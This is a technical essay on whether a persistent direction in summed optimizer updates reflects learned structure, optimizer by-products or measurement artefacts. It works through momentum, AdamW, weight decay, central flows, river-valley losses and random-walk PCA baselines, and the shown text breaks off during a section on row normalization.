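# Cumulative optimizer updates as a signal of dominant directions in training

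## Why a sum of updates can show what one gradient hides

An accumulated update is the net change in a neural network's parameters over a stretch of training. Training makes thousands of small changes, each computed from a small random sample of the data, so any single change is mostly noise. But over a few hundred steps, the changes can add up to movement in a consistent direction. Yongzhong Xu describes such directions in a series of 2026 preprints. One of them, *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026), calls the dominant direction the "backbone" of a run. Summing updates can also produce a dominant direction for uninteresting reasons, so finding one doesn't settle whether it reflects anything the network has learned.

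### Parameters, gradients and steps

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the entries of large weight matrices. Listed in order, they form a vector θ, which is a point in a D-dimensional space, where D is the number of parameters. Even a single block of a small language model can have 3.1 million parameters. Training moves θ along a path through this space.

The loss measures how badly the network predicts, averaged over the data. Its gradient is the vector of D slopes, one per parameter, and a small move against the gradient lowers the loss fastest. Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much compute, so training estimates it from a batch of B examples. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) describe the statistics of this estimate in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If the examples are drawn independently, the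 estimate equals the true gradient on average, and its variance falls as 1/B. When B is small, each step is mostly noise, but many steps in succession average the noise out, much as one step with a larger batch would.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Write u(t) for the change it makes at step t, so that θ(t) = θ(t−1) + u(t). Add these equations over a window of N steps and all the intermediate positions cancel:

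u(t+1) + u(t+2) + … + u(t+N) = θ(t+N) − θ(t)

The identity is exact for every optimizer. It also lets us compute the accumulated update from two saved copies of the parameters (checkpoints), without any stored gradients. However, the difference includes everything that moved the parameters, whether or not it came from the data. If the window starts at the beginning of training, or at some other fixed checkpoint, the accumulated update is the displacement.

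### SGD, momentum, AdamW and weight decay

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, takes the step −ηg, where g is the gradient for one batch and η is the learning rate. If the learning rate is constant, the accumulated update is the sum of the batch gradients multiplied by −η.

Momentum replaces the gradient g with a running average m, updated at each step as m ← β₁m + (1−β₁)g. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, the weight of each past gradient shrinks by a tenth every step, so m averages over roughly ten batches.

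AdamW keeps a second running average, ν, of the squared gradient, separately for each parameter, and divides m by the square root of ν. A parameter whose gradients are small but steady can then move as far as one whose gradients are large. In the notation of *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), AdamW also multiplies the parameters at each step by κ = 1 − ηζ, so the whole step reads

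θ ← κθ − η m/(√ν + ε)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default optimizer in many modern frameworks.

The factor κ applies weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero regardless of the data. An older way to keep weights small was to add a penalty on their squared size to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two methods are equivalent for plain SGD (after rescaling by the learning rate) but not for optimizers such as Adam, where the penalty's gradient passes through m and ν with the rest of the gradient. They created AdamW by separating the decay from the gradient. The decay at each step is tiny, but it is always toward zero. At η = 0.001 and ζ = 0.5, κ is 0.9995, and 200 steps of decay alone would shrink every weight by nearly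 a tenth. With ζ = 0.01, a common setting, the shrinkage over 200 steps is about 0.2%.

### How close to perpendicular random directions are

Researchers measure whether an update points along some direction v by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Alignment here means the absolute value of this cosine, which ranges from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for parallel ones. Dropping the sign makes sense when the method that finds v doesn't distinguish v from −v, but it also discards whether the update points along v or against it, which turns out to matter.

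In a plane, two directions picked at random have a mean absolute cosine of 0.64. In high dimensions the figure collapses. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the reason in a few lines. Take one of the two vectors as the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of its D coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/D, and the typical cosine is 1/√D. For large D a coordinate behaves almost like a Gaussian variable, whose mean absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Hence

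mean |cos| ≈ √(2/(πD))

For D = 3.1 million this is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, an angle of 89.97 degrees. For D = 25 million it is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

This value is the noise floor, and a cosine rarely lands far above it by chance. Bandeira and colleagues derive a bound for this: for large D, the probability that |cos| exceeds √(ρ/D) is at most e^(−ρ/3). In 3.1 million dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 (an angle of 89.4 degrees) is more than twenty times the floor. It corresponds to ρ = 310, which gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁴.

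All this assumes that every direction is equally likely, which may not be true of gradient noise. If the noise were spread evenly over only 10,000 directions, and v lay in their span, a typical cosine would be 0.01 even with no signal. An alignment above 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ therefore rules out noise spread evenly over all directions, but little else.

### The square-root-of-N argument

Suppose that every batch gradient, scaled to length one, has the same small cosine c with a fixed direction v. Each can then be written as

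gᵢ = c v + √(1−c²) nᵢ

where nᵢ is a noise vector of length one, perpendicular to v. Now add N of them. The parts along v all agree, so they add up to a length of Nc. The noise parts do not agree. The squared length of their sum is N plus all the cross products between different nᵢ, and if the noise vectors are independent with mean zero, those cross products vanish on average. The sideways length is therefore about √N. The cosine of the sum with v is

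Nc / √(N²c² + N(1−c²)) = c√N / √(1 + (N−1)c²)

When c√N is small, the denominator on the right is close to 1, so the cosine is about c√N. For c = 0.01 and N = 200, the cosine is about 0.14. A direction that accounts for 0.01% of a single gradient's squared length then accounts for about 2% of the squared length of the sum.

| Steps N | Length along v | Sideways length | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
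| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 2 | 14.1 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.71 |

*The case c = 0.01, by the full formula.*

The sideways column keeps growing because noise accumulates in a sum, though more slowly than the drift. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) makes the same point about directions that barely affect the training loss. Nothing pulls the parameters back along these directions, so the squared displacement from noise alone grows in proportion to the number of steps. A network can therefore end up far from its starting point in directions unrelated to its task.

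Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a version of this separation for a network's predictions on test data. They split each batch gradient into its expected value, given the training history, and a fluctuation around that value. The effect of the expected part can grow linearly with training time, while the effect of the fluctuations grows only as its square root. The proof assumes only that each fluctuation averages zero given that history, which is weaker than full independence, so it holds even though every gradient comes from a different point on the training path.

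They also find that summing over steps, though it separates a steady pull from batch noise, does not separate a general pattern in the data from a quirk of the particular training set. The average gradient over a training set of n examples contains chance features of that sample. Under their stability assumption these are small, of order 1/√n, but they recur at every step, so they too can add up linearly.

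The formula also depends on c keeping its sign. If half of 200 gradients have cosine +0.01 with v and the other half −0.01, the mean absolute cosine is 0.01, but the sum has no drift along v. A sum can show what one gradient hides when c is small but steady. Suppose c stays at 2 × 10⁻⁴. In 3.1 million dimensions, chance alone scatters a single gradient's cosine by about 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is too much for c to be visible. After 200 steps, the sum has an expected cosine of 0.0028, about five times the scatter. Distinguishing these two cases requires a signed average of the cosines over many batches, because absolute values discard the sign.

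The noise terms are also only roughly independent, because most training runs shuffle the dataset and go through it once per epoch instead of drawing each batch afresh. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that, with the parameters held fixed, the noise over a whole epoch sums to exactly zero, because the batch gradients then average to the full gradient. Any two noise terms from an epoch of M batches therefore have a slight negative correlation, −1/(M−1). With M = 1,000, the sideways length after 200 steps falls from 14.1 to 12.7, and the cosine in the worked case rises from 0.14 to 0.16. The parameters move in a real run, so the cancellation is incomplete, but its effect is still visible. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports that, on a small network trained on handwritten digits, shuffling significantly reduced the spread between repeated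 runs compared with drawing each batch afresh. For a window shorter than an epoch, c√N is therefore, if anything, a little low.

### Finding a direction that nobody chose in advance

In practice, researchers have to extract v from the run, and the standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD). They stack the displacements at T successive checkpoints as the rows of a T-by-D matrix. The SVD splits this matrix into a sum of pieces, each with a direction in parameter space, a list of coordinates that locates every checkpoint along that direction, and a singular value σ that gives the piece's overall size. The directions are perpendicular, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. As Bandeira and colleagues note, the squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its transpose. That product is only T by T, so fifty checkpoints of a network with millions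 of parameters reduce to a fifty-by-fifty problem.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next, and so on. It normally subtracts the average point first, and the rest is the same calculation as singular value decomposition (SVD). *Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis* (Wall, Rechtsteiner and Rocha, 2003) explains this for gene-expression data. The first component's share of the total variation is σ₁² divided by the sum of all the σ², where the σ are the singular values. A direction that accounts for most of a run's displacement is the drift direction, which Xu calls the backbone.

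PCA returns a first component for any set of points, so the existence of one is not a finding.

### Three things a persistent direction could be

The most interesting possibility is that the sum reveals learned structure. If some change to the network lowers the loss on batch after batch, the gradients all contain a small component in that direction, and summing the updates makes it easier to detect. Much of the work on this possibility uses grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training set to generalizing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described it in small networks trained on algorithmically generated data, where accuracy on unseen examples could go from chance to perfect well after the network had fitted its training examples. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced it on images, language and molecules, and linked it to the overall size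 of the weights. Grokking is useful here because researchers can identify when in training the network generalizes. If a direction in parameter space carries what the network learned, something about that direction should change around then.

A persistent direction could instead be a by-product of the optimizer. Weight decay pushes the same way at every step, and AdamW's rescaling changes which small biases remain in the sum. Weights can drift steadily even when the data contain no pattern. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that when a simple network was trained on pairs of random numbers, its weights drifted toward negative values under every activation function tested. In the paper's tests on real images, momentum made drift much faster. The architecture also plays a part, since the only network without negative drift used batch normalization, a layer that re-centres the signals inside the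 network. These experiments measured a shift in the weights layer by layer, not a dominant direction of a whole run, so they show only that the by-product explanation is possible.

The direction could also be an artefact of measurement. The sum of 10,000 steps of length one in independent random directions has a length of about 100. Because each step is part of that sum, its cosine with the sum is about 1/100, or 0.01. A run of 200 consecutive steps has a cosine of about 200/(14.1 × 100), or 0.14. These numbers match the worked case, but here v is only the direction from the start of a random walk to its end. A new random vector that was not among the 10,000 would have a cosine with v at the noise floor. So if v was computed from the same run, chance alone can produce a gradient at the noise floor and a 200-step update far above it.

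These explanations make different predictions, although two of them can both be true because an optimizer may amplify a push that comes from the data. An artefact should appear just as strongly in a simulated walk of the same length. A by-product of the optimizer should change with the optimizer and persist when the data contain nothing to learn. Learned structure should change with the task, and suppressing movement along it should damage what the network can do.

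## Theory of how the optimizer shapes the sum

The square-root-of-N argument treats every step as one batch gradient of fixed length. An AdamW step is more complicated, because it blends recent gradients, rescales each parameter separately and shrinks the weights. With a constant learning rate, adding up N of these steps gives

θ(t+N) − θ(t) = −η Σ m(s)/(√ν(s) + ε) − ηζ Σ θ(s−1)

where both sums run over the steps s in the window. The first sum contains momentum and adaptive scaling, and the second contains weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's full algorithm also corrects m and ν for having started at zero, but for m at β₁ = 0.9 the correction falls below 1% within 44 steps.

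Xu attributes the drift direction to the first sum and proposes two mechanisms: momentum accumulates weak but persistent biases in the gradients, and adaptive scaling suppresses updates to parameters whose gradients are inconsistent. The algebra supports the second mechanism under a certain condition and implies that the first contributes little.

### Momentum barely changes a long sum

Rearranging the momentum rule, m ← β₁m + (1−β₁)g, and adding it up over a window gives an exact identity:

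Σ m = Σ g + β₁/(1−β₁) × (m at the start − m at the end)

For β₁ = 0.9, the factor in front of the bracket is 9. The correction depends only on the two ends of the window, so it doesn't grow with N. The sum includes only 10% of the last gradient's eventual effect, 65% of the tenth from last's, and more than 99% of the fiftieth from last's. In total, it leaves out nine gradients' worth at the end and includes an equal amount from before the window, which is a small adjustment over 200 steps.

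Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, calculate how momentum affects noise when the gradients have a constant mean and independent Gaussian errors with variance σ². Momentum divides the noise variance of a single step by (1+β₁)/(1−β₁), which is 19 at β₁ = 0.9. But it only reduces the variance of a 200-step sum from 200σ² to about 190σ², because consecutive momentum steps reuse the same gradients, so their errors are correlated and average out more slowly.

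In the earlier worked case, each gradient has a cosine of 0.01 with the drift direction. Momentum raises the cosine of a single step to about 0.044 and that of the 200-step sum from 0.140 to 0.143.

Xu describes momentum as a low-pass filter that improves the signal-to-noise ratio of persistent gradient components, which is true of a single step. A 200-step sum is also a low-pass filter, with a window twenty times as long as momentum's memory, so momentum removes almost no further noise from it. If accumulated updates align with a direction that single gradients don't, the summing is enough to explain the alignment and would also produce it under plain SGD.

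The identity treats the gradients as fixed, but in a real run momentum also changes the parameters and therefore the later gradients. Wang and colleagues prove that this makes little difference at small learning rates, where SGD with and without momentum reach similar distributions of parameters over roughly 1/η steps. They also found limited benefit from momentum in small- and medium-batch training on ImageNet (a large image dataset) and in fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-large. AdamW divides m by √ν before the sum is taken, but the identity still holds approximately for each parameter if √ν changes slowly over ten steps. That assumption is safe at β₂ = 0.999, where ν averages over about 1,000 steps, and rougher at Xu's setting of 0.95, where ν averages over about 20.

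### Adaptive scaling favours consistent parameters

Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrite the scaled step, ignoring ε, as

m/√ν = sign(m) / √(1 + (ν − m²)/m²)

Since ν averages the squared gradient, ν − m² estimates the gradient's variance. The step therefore depends on the sign of the average gradient and on the ratio of the gradient's variance to its squared mean. If a parameter's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation s, and ν has a long memory, the average step is close to μ/√(μ² + s²) times the learning rate.

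Consider two parameters with the same mean gradient of 0.1, one much noisier than the other.

| | Noisy parameter | Consistent parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gradient | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average SGD step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average Adam step | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Drift over 200 SGD steps | 20 | 20 |
| Noise over 200 SGD steps | 14 | 1.4 |
| Drift over 200 Adam steps | 20 | 141 |
| Noise over 200 Adam steps | 14 | 10 |

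*Steps, drift and noise in units of the learning rate, ignoring signs.*

SGD's drift lies midway between the two axes, while Adam's lies within eight degrees of the consistent parameter's axis. Balles and Hennig give a reason to favor the consistent parameter. With Gaussian noise, a single gradient has the correct sign 54% of the time for the noisy parameter and 84% of the time for the consistent one. The best multipliers for sign-only steps are then 0.08 and 0.68, close to Adam's 0.10 and 0.71.

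Dividing a parameter's gradients by a constant can't improve that parameter's signal-to-noise ratio. After 200 steps with either optimizer, drift is 1.4 times the noise in the noisy parameter and 14 times the noise in the consistent one. But the division changes how much each parameter contributes to the whole vector. For both parameters together, the ratio of drift to noise rises from about 2 with SGD to about 8 with Adam, which is the effect Xu describes.

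Adaptive scaling can also make drift less visible. Suppose one parameter's gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another's has mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.1. Under SGD the first parameter dominates, and the ratio of drift to noise after 200 steps is about 14. Adam enlarges the second parameter's updates, which are nearly all noise, and the ratio drops to about 8. So adaptive scaling makes drift more visible only if the parameters with the largest gradient noise are also the least consistent ones. Whether transformers meet this condition is an empirical question, and Xu's comparison with SGD and sweep over β₂ are relevant evidence.

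Later work explains the scaling the same way. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) derives the signal-to-noise ratio by treating Adam's averages as running estimates of a Gaussian's mean and variance. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) approximates ν, after an initial period, by each parameter's gradient-noise variance. Adam is then roughly SGD with a fixed multiplier for each parameter when noise dominates, plus momentum that averages only recent gradients.

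A drift direction found under AdamW can lie along parameters that hardly affect the loss. The consistent parameter would still move 0.71 per step if all its gradients were a thousand times smaller, as long as ε stayed negligible. The direction also depends on the choice of coordinates, because Adam rescales each parameter separately. Balles and Hennig tested the sign part of Adam on 100-dimensional quadratic losses with very uneven curvature. Sign-based updates clearly beat SGD when the steep and flat directions lined up with the axes, but did about as well as SGD after a random rotation. Rotating the problem only rotates the path of plain SGD.

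### Weight decay is coherent without learning anything

The second sum is about −Nηζθ after N steps of decay, as long as the parameters barely move, so it grows in proportion to N and not to its square root. It points exactly toward the origin because every weight shrinks at the same relative rate. Loshchilov and Hutter point out that weights with large gradients would shrink less under the older L2 penalty method.

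If every gradient in a run is zero, the parameters after t steps are κᵗθ(0), and the displacement is −(1 − κᵗ)θ(0). Every checkpoint therefore lies on one straight line, and the drift direction is the random initialization with its sign reversed. The first-component share is 100%, and any 200-step update has an alignment of exactly 1 with the drift direction, although the network has seen no data.

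In a real run the parameters equal the initialization plus the displacement, so weight decay shrinks both what remains of the random starting weights and the drift that has built up. A late update made up mostly of decay could therefore have a high unsigned alignment with the drift direction while undoing the drift, and only the signed cosine would reveal this.

The two sums can also cancel. A parameter with an average Adam step of a stops moving, on average, once its size reaches a/ζ. At Xu's weight decay of 0.5, the noisy parameter in the table would settle at about 0.2 and the consistent one at about 1.4. Getting there takes on the order of 1/(ηζ) steps, which is 2,000 at Xu's peak learning rate of 0.001. After that, the gradients push as steadily as before, but the later updates add up to almost nothing. An experimenter comparing two checkpoints from this period can't tell whether the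 gradients are balanced by decay or no longer have a consistent direction, unless the gradient and decay parts were logged separately during training.

### Oscillation and central flows

Large steps can also hide a drift by making the parameters oscillate, even when every gradient uses the whole dataset and so has no sampling noise. For a one-dimensional loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηS)x. If S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction and is given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

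In full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then stays near it, a regime known as the edge of stability. The gradient along the direction of highest curvature keeps changing sign and can be much larger than the steady part of the gradient. When the updates are summed, these alternating terms cancel in pairs, so their total stays within about the size of one oscillation, however many steps are summed. A sum of independent noise over N steps would grow as √N.

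Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derive the smoothed path that remains. Write the position as w = w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the local time average, u the steepest direction and x the current displacement along it. Expanding the gradient around w̄ gives

∇L(w) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS u + ½x² ∇S(w̄)

Over a few oscillations x averages to zero, and the middle term disappears. But x² doesn't average to zero. If σ² is its mean, the smoothed path follows

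dw̄/dt = −η [∇L(w̄) + ½σ² ∇S(w̄)]

This is the central flow for one oscillating direction. Cohen and colleagues determine σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η, which gives σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖². Averaging removes the oscillation but leaves a steady push toward flatter regions, which is absent from the gradient at the averaged position. That push is hard to attribute to the data or the optimizer alone, because the loss determines ∇S and the learning rate determines the value at which the sharpness stops.

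For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the corresponding equation is

dw̄/dt = −(η/√ν) ⊙ [∇L(w̄) + ½∇⟨Σ, H(w̄)⟩]

where ⊙ means multiplication parameter by parameter, Σ is the covariance of the oscillations and H is the Hessian. The oscillations also inflate ν, so the optimizer takes smaller steps in the parameters that oscillate. The inconsistency that adaptive scaling suppresses may thus have nothing to do with which examples were in the batch.

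Cohen and colleagues tested the theory by running optimizers alongside their central flows. In one test, they trained a vision transformer by gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and it reached the edge of stability at about step 3,000. From there, the central flow stayed close to the real trajectory in parameter space, while gradient flow, the path of infinitely small steps, moved away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations along each steep direction. The measured training loss went up and down, while the loss along the central flow fell steadily. The match was similar for RMSProp on an image network. Cohen and colleagues also tested a simplified RMSProp with one shared step size, removing the curvature term from its flow. The altered flow was faster at first but slower in the long run, because it entered sharper regions where only small steps are stable.

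The derivation is heuristic, and the tests use full-batch training without momentum or weight decay. Together they are good evidence that a smoothed path can be predictable even when single steps look erratic, but they don't cover Xu's runs, which used AdamW and small batches.

### The river valley

A second account brings sampling noise back in. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture the loss surface of a language model as a steep valley with a river along its floor. Training bounces between the hillsides while slowly moving downstream. Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. Their simplest example is

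L(x, y) = ½γx² − y

where the river is the line x = 0 and the loss falls as y grows.

The valley walls stop sideways noise from accumulating, which changes the earlier arithmetic. With γ = 10, η = 0.01, and gradient noise along x with a standard deviation of 100, each step moves about 1 sideways and 0.01 downstream, so its cosine with the downstream direction is about 0.01, as before. But the walls also pull x a tenth of the way back toward the river at every step, so its typical distance from the river levels off at about 2.3.

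| Steps N | Cosine with the drift, free random walk | Cosine with the river, valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

*Both columns use the typical sideways length.*

A real network would fall between these columns, since it has many flat directions with no walls to contain the noise. Wen and colleagues' theorem for SGD excludes such directions by assuming that the river is straight and that there is noise only across it. Under those assumptions, progress downstream is nearly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, and the expected loss is the loss on the river plus a "hill" term proportional to the learning rate.

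The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate high for most of training and then cuts it quickly. The loss stays high during the constant phase and drops sharply at the end. In the river picture, this happens because the optimizer makes progress throughout the constant phase, but oscillations hide that progress.

Wen and colleagues tested the picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They took checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be if the checkpoints were on opposite sides of a valley. When they decayed the learning rate between the two points, the loss fell smoothly along the line. The line between two checkpoints is the accumulated update, so at a constant learning rate, even an update spanning 5 billion tokens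 includes some movement across the valley.

*Through the River* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested for sideways displacement by briefly decaying a small learning rate to zero from saved checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model. This should remove the displacement with little movement downstream. The loss dropped sharply for AdamW but hardly at all for Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant that averages the parameters as it trains. The drop returned when the variant's momentum was poorly chosen. Averaging positions, like summing steps, seems to cancel the motion across the valley. *AMUSE* (2026) cites related evidence that updates along only the steepest directions fail to reduce the training loss, while updates along the remaining directions still reduce it.

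Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* that for a flat, gently curving river, momentum hardly changes the speed downstream at a fixed learning rate. Momentum does, however, raise the largest stable learning rate by a factor of about (1+β)/(1−β), or 19 at β = 0.9, because a gradient that flips sign every step shrinks by the same factor in the running average. They trained a 20-million-parameter model on simple stories using SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, the final validation loss was 2.066 without momentum and 2.065 with β = 0.9. At a learning rate of 1, training diverged without momentum and reached a loss of 1.781 with it. Momentum can therefore lengthen the drift by allowing larger steps.

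The mechanism shared by both accounts is easiest to see in the model from *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025). Its loss is c(y) + ½a(y)x², so the valley's curvature a can change along the river. The slope along y is c′(y) + ½a′(y)x². Averaged over the fast motion in x, the second term becomes a steady force away from stretches where the valley narrows, like the curvature term in a central flow. Noise in x can therefore change the drift along y even if the noise averages to zero. In the worked valley, where x² averages about 5.3, a curvature that rose by 0.38 per unit of y would halt the drift.

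Wen and colleagues use a toy language of cities and their residents' names to suggest a link between movement along the river and what the network learns. At the optimum, the curvature of each city's part of the loss equals 1 − ΣP², where the P are the probabilities of the names. With two names split 95 to 5 this is 0.095, and with an even split it is 0.5, so predictable names produce flatter directions than uncertain ones. In this toy model, the network learned the predictable names during the constant learning rate phase and improved on the uncertain ones during the decay phase. The result plausibly connects drift to knowledge, but only in a model simple enough for each city to have its own parameters.

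The theory doesn't explain why a large network should have a single drift direction. Wen and colleagues assume a one-dimensional river and leave rivers with more dimensions to future work. Their account implies that the drift should follow some of the flattest directions available. Xu's curvature estimates don't fit this easily, because at all four reported checkpoints the loss is more curved along the backbone than along random directions on average. A bend in the river could explain the mismatch, since a straight line fitted to a whole run would then cut across the valley walls.

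## How the direction is measured, and what a random walk scores

Fitting one line to a whole run requires choosing whether to subtract the average position first, how much weight to give late checkpoints, and which updates to compare with the line afterwards. Each choice changes the score that pure noise would get, and some of those scores are high. A random walk with no preferred direction can have more than 80% of its squared displacement along one component.

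The baseline walk takes T independent steps u₁, …, u_T, all of length one. Each stands for everything the optimizer did between two successive checkpoints, perhaps a few hundred updates. In millions of dimensions such steps are almost exactly perpendicular, so two different steps have a dot product of about 0. The displacement x(t) = u₁ + … + u_t then satisfies

x(s) · x(t) = min(s, t)

because the two displacements share their first min(s, t) steps and nothing else. Checkpoints 40 and 50 share forty steps, so their displacements have a cosine of 40/√(40 × 50) = 0.89, even though the ten steps in between went in unrelated directions. Most of the high scores come from this overlap.

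### Uncentered PCA

The basic measurement takes four operations.

1. Subtract the initial parameters from every checkpoint, which leaves T displacements.
2. Compute the T-by-T matrix of their dot products.
3. Find its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … (the squared singular values) and its first eigenvector e, scaled to length one.
4. Divide λ₁ by the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. This is the first-component share. The direction itself is v = Σ e(t) x(t)/√λ₁.

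For the random walk, the matrix has the entries min(s, t). Its eigenvalues are easiest to find by rescaling time to run from 0 to 1 and letting T grow, which turns the walk into a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The eigenvalue equation is then

∫₀¹ min(s, t) f(s) ds = λ f(t)

Differentiating twice gives λf″ = −f. The equation itself forces f(0) = 0, and its first derivative forces f′(1) = 0. The only curves that satisfy all this are sine waves that start at zero and are flat at the end, f = sin((k − ½)πt), with λ = 1/((k − ½)²π²). Hassler and Hosseinkouchack (2021), in *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes*, list the same curves for the process's Karhunen–Loève expansion, which writes a random process as a sum of fixed curves with independent random sizes. (Their λ is the reciprocal of the one here.) The diagonal entries integrate to ½,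 so component k has a share of

8/(π²(2k − 1)²)

or 81.1% for the first component, 9.0% for the second and 3.2% for the third. Fifty checkpoints are already enough for the limit to hold. The exact first eigenvalue is 1/(4 sin²(π/(4T + 2))), which at T = 50 is 1,034 out of a total of 1,275, or 81.1%. Xu's shares of 78% to 81% for single transformer blocks are no higher than this.

The random walk's coordinate along its own first component follows a quarter of a sine wave, rising from zero to its maximum at the last checkpoint. At that point, the first component accounts for 81% of the squared displacement. A coordinate that grows steadily through training is therefore not evidence that the updates consistently push the weights in that direction.

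A real drift that supplies half of the final squared displacement raises the share only from 81% to 88%. In the worked case from earlier, each step has a cosine of 0.01 with a fixed direction, and after 10,000 steps the drift and the noise have each covered a distance of 100. In rescaled time the dot products become min(s, t) + st, and differentiating twice as before gives tan ω = 2ω, with λ = 1/ω². The smallest solution is ω = 1.166, so λ₁ = 0.736 out of a total of 0.833, which is 88%.

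### Centered PCA and the comparison with real networks

Ordinary PCA subtracts the average displacement before the second operation. Xu deliberately skips this step, arguing that centering removes the steady drift and distributes it across all components. That is wrong for a steady drift, because points spaced evenly along a straight line still lie on a straight line after their average is subtracted, and the first component's share is 100% either way. Centering does hide a displacement that happens early and then stays constant, because that displacement shifts nearly every checkpoint by the same amount. In the worked case, drift is easier to separate from noise with centering, which gives a first-component share of 61% for noise alone and 74% with the drift.

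The 61% comes from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They collect the positions of an n-step walk as the rows of a matrix X and its steps as the rows of R, so that SX = R, where S takes the difference between each row and the one before. If the steps are perpendicular and of length one, RRᵀ is the identity matrix and XXᵀ = (SᵀS)⁻¹. The matrix SᵀS is simple, with 2 along the diagonal, −1 on either side of it, and a 1 in the last corner. For a long walk it behaves like a circulant matrix, in which every row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of circulant matrices are waves. Its eigenvalues are 2[1 − cos(πk/n)]. Inverting them gives

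λ_k = 1/(2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

Centering removes the constant wave and leaves the others alone. Since the numbers 1/k² add up to π²/6, the share of component k is

6/(π²k²)

or 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8% for the first three. The first 12 components together have about 95% and the first 66 about 99%.

The published derivation of this result contains a slip. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein divide by n(n + 1)/2, the diagonal sum of the uncentered matrix, which would put the first component at 20%. They reach the right formula by requiring the shares to add up to one. Dividing by the diagonal sum of the centered matrix, (n² − 1)/6, gives 6/(π²k²) directly. The continuous-time version agrees with this formula. *Karhunen-Loève expansions of mean-centered Wiener processes* (Deheuvels, 2006) proves that the centered process is a sum of the cosine waves √2 cos(kπt), with independent Gaussian coefficients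 of variance 1/(k²π²).

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested their formula on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and it matched closely. The formula also holds when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which a second simulation confirmed, but the noise must occupy many more directions than the walk has steps. They also show that momentum does not change the shares in the limit of a long walk.

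The walk's coordinate along component k is a cosine wave with k half-waves, so plotting one component against another produces a Lissajous curve, the curve that two perpendicular oscillations trace. For the first two components this is a parabola, since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. Training that appears to move out along one direction and bend smoothly back along another may therefore show only the curve that a random walk produces.

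They then compared these results with two trained models. One was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, trained by SGD for 10,000 steps to a validation accuracy of 29.1%. Early in training, the shares of its successive components fell more steeply than a random walk's, a sign of directed motion. By the middle of training, the shares after the first had flattened, as they do for a random walk that a restoring force holds near a minimum.

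Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps using SGD with momentum. They recorded its parameters at every step in the first, middle and last 1,500, and at every hundredth step of the whole run. The components' shares generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger, most of all at the end of training. In the plots, the tips of the parabola bent slightly outward. They interpreted both features as movement in a consistent direction over long stretches, in effect a random walk with a large drift.

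This network reached a validation accuracy of 71.46%, so a network can learn a great deal while its trajectory resembles a random walk in nearly all components. The excess in the first component distinguished the trajectory from noise, and measuring that excess requires the right baseline.

### Row normalization

In both versions of PCA described so far, late checkpoints dominate because they are farther from the start. In uncentered PCA of a random walk with fifty checkpoints, the last ten contribute 36% of the total squared displacement and the first ten contribute 4%. Row normalization divides each displacement by its own length before PCA, so all checkpoints count equally.

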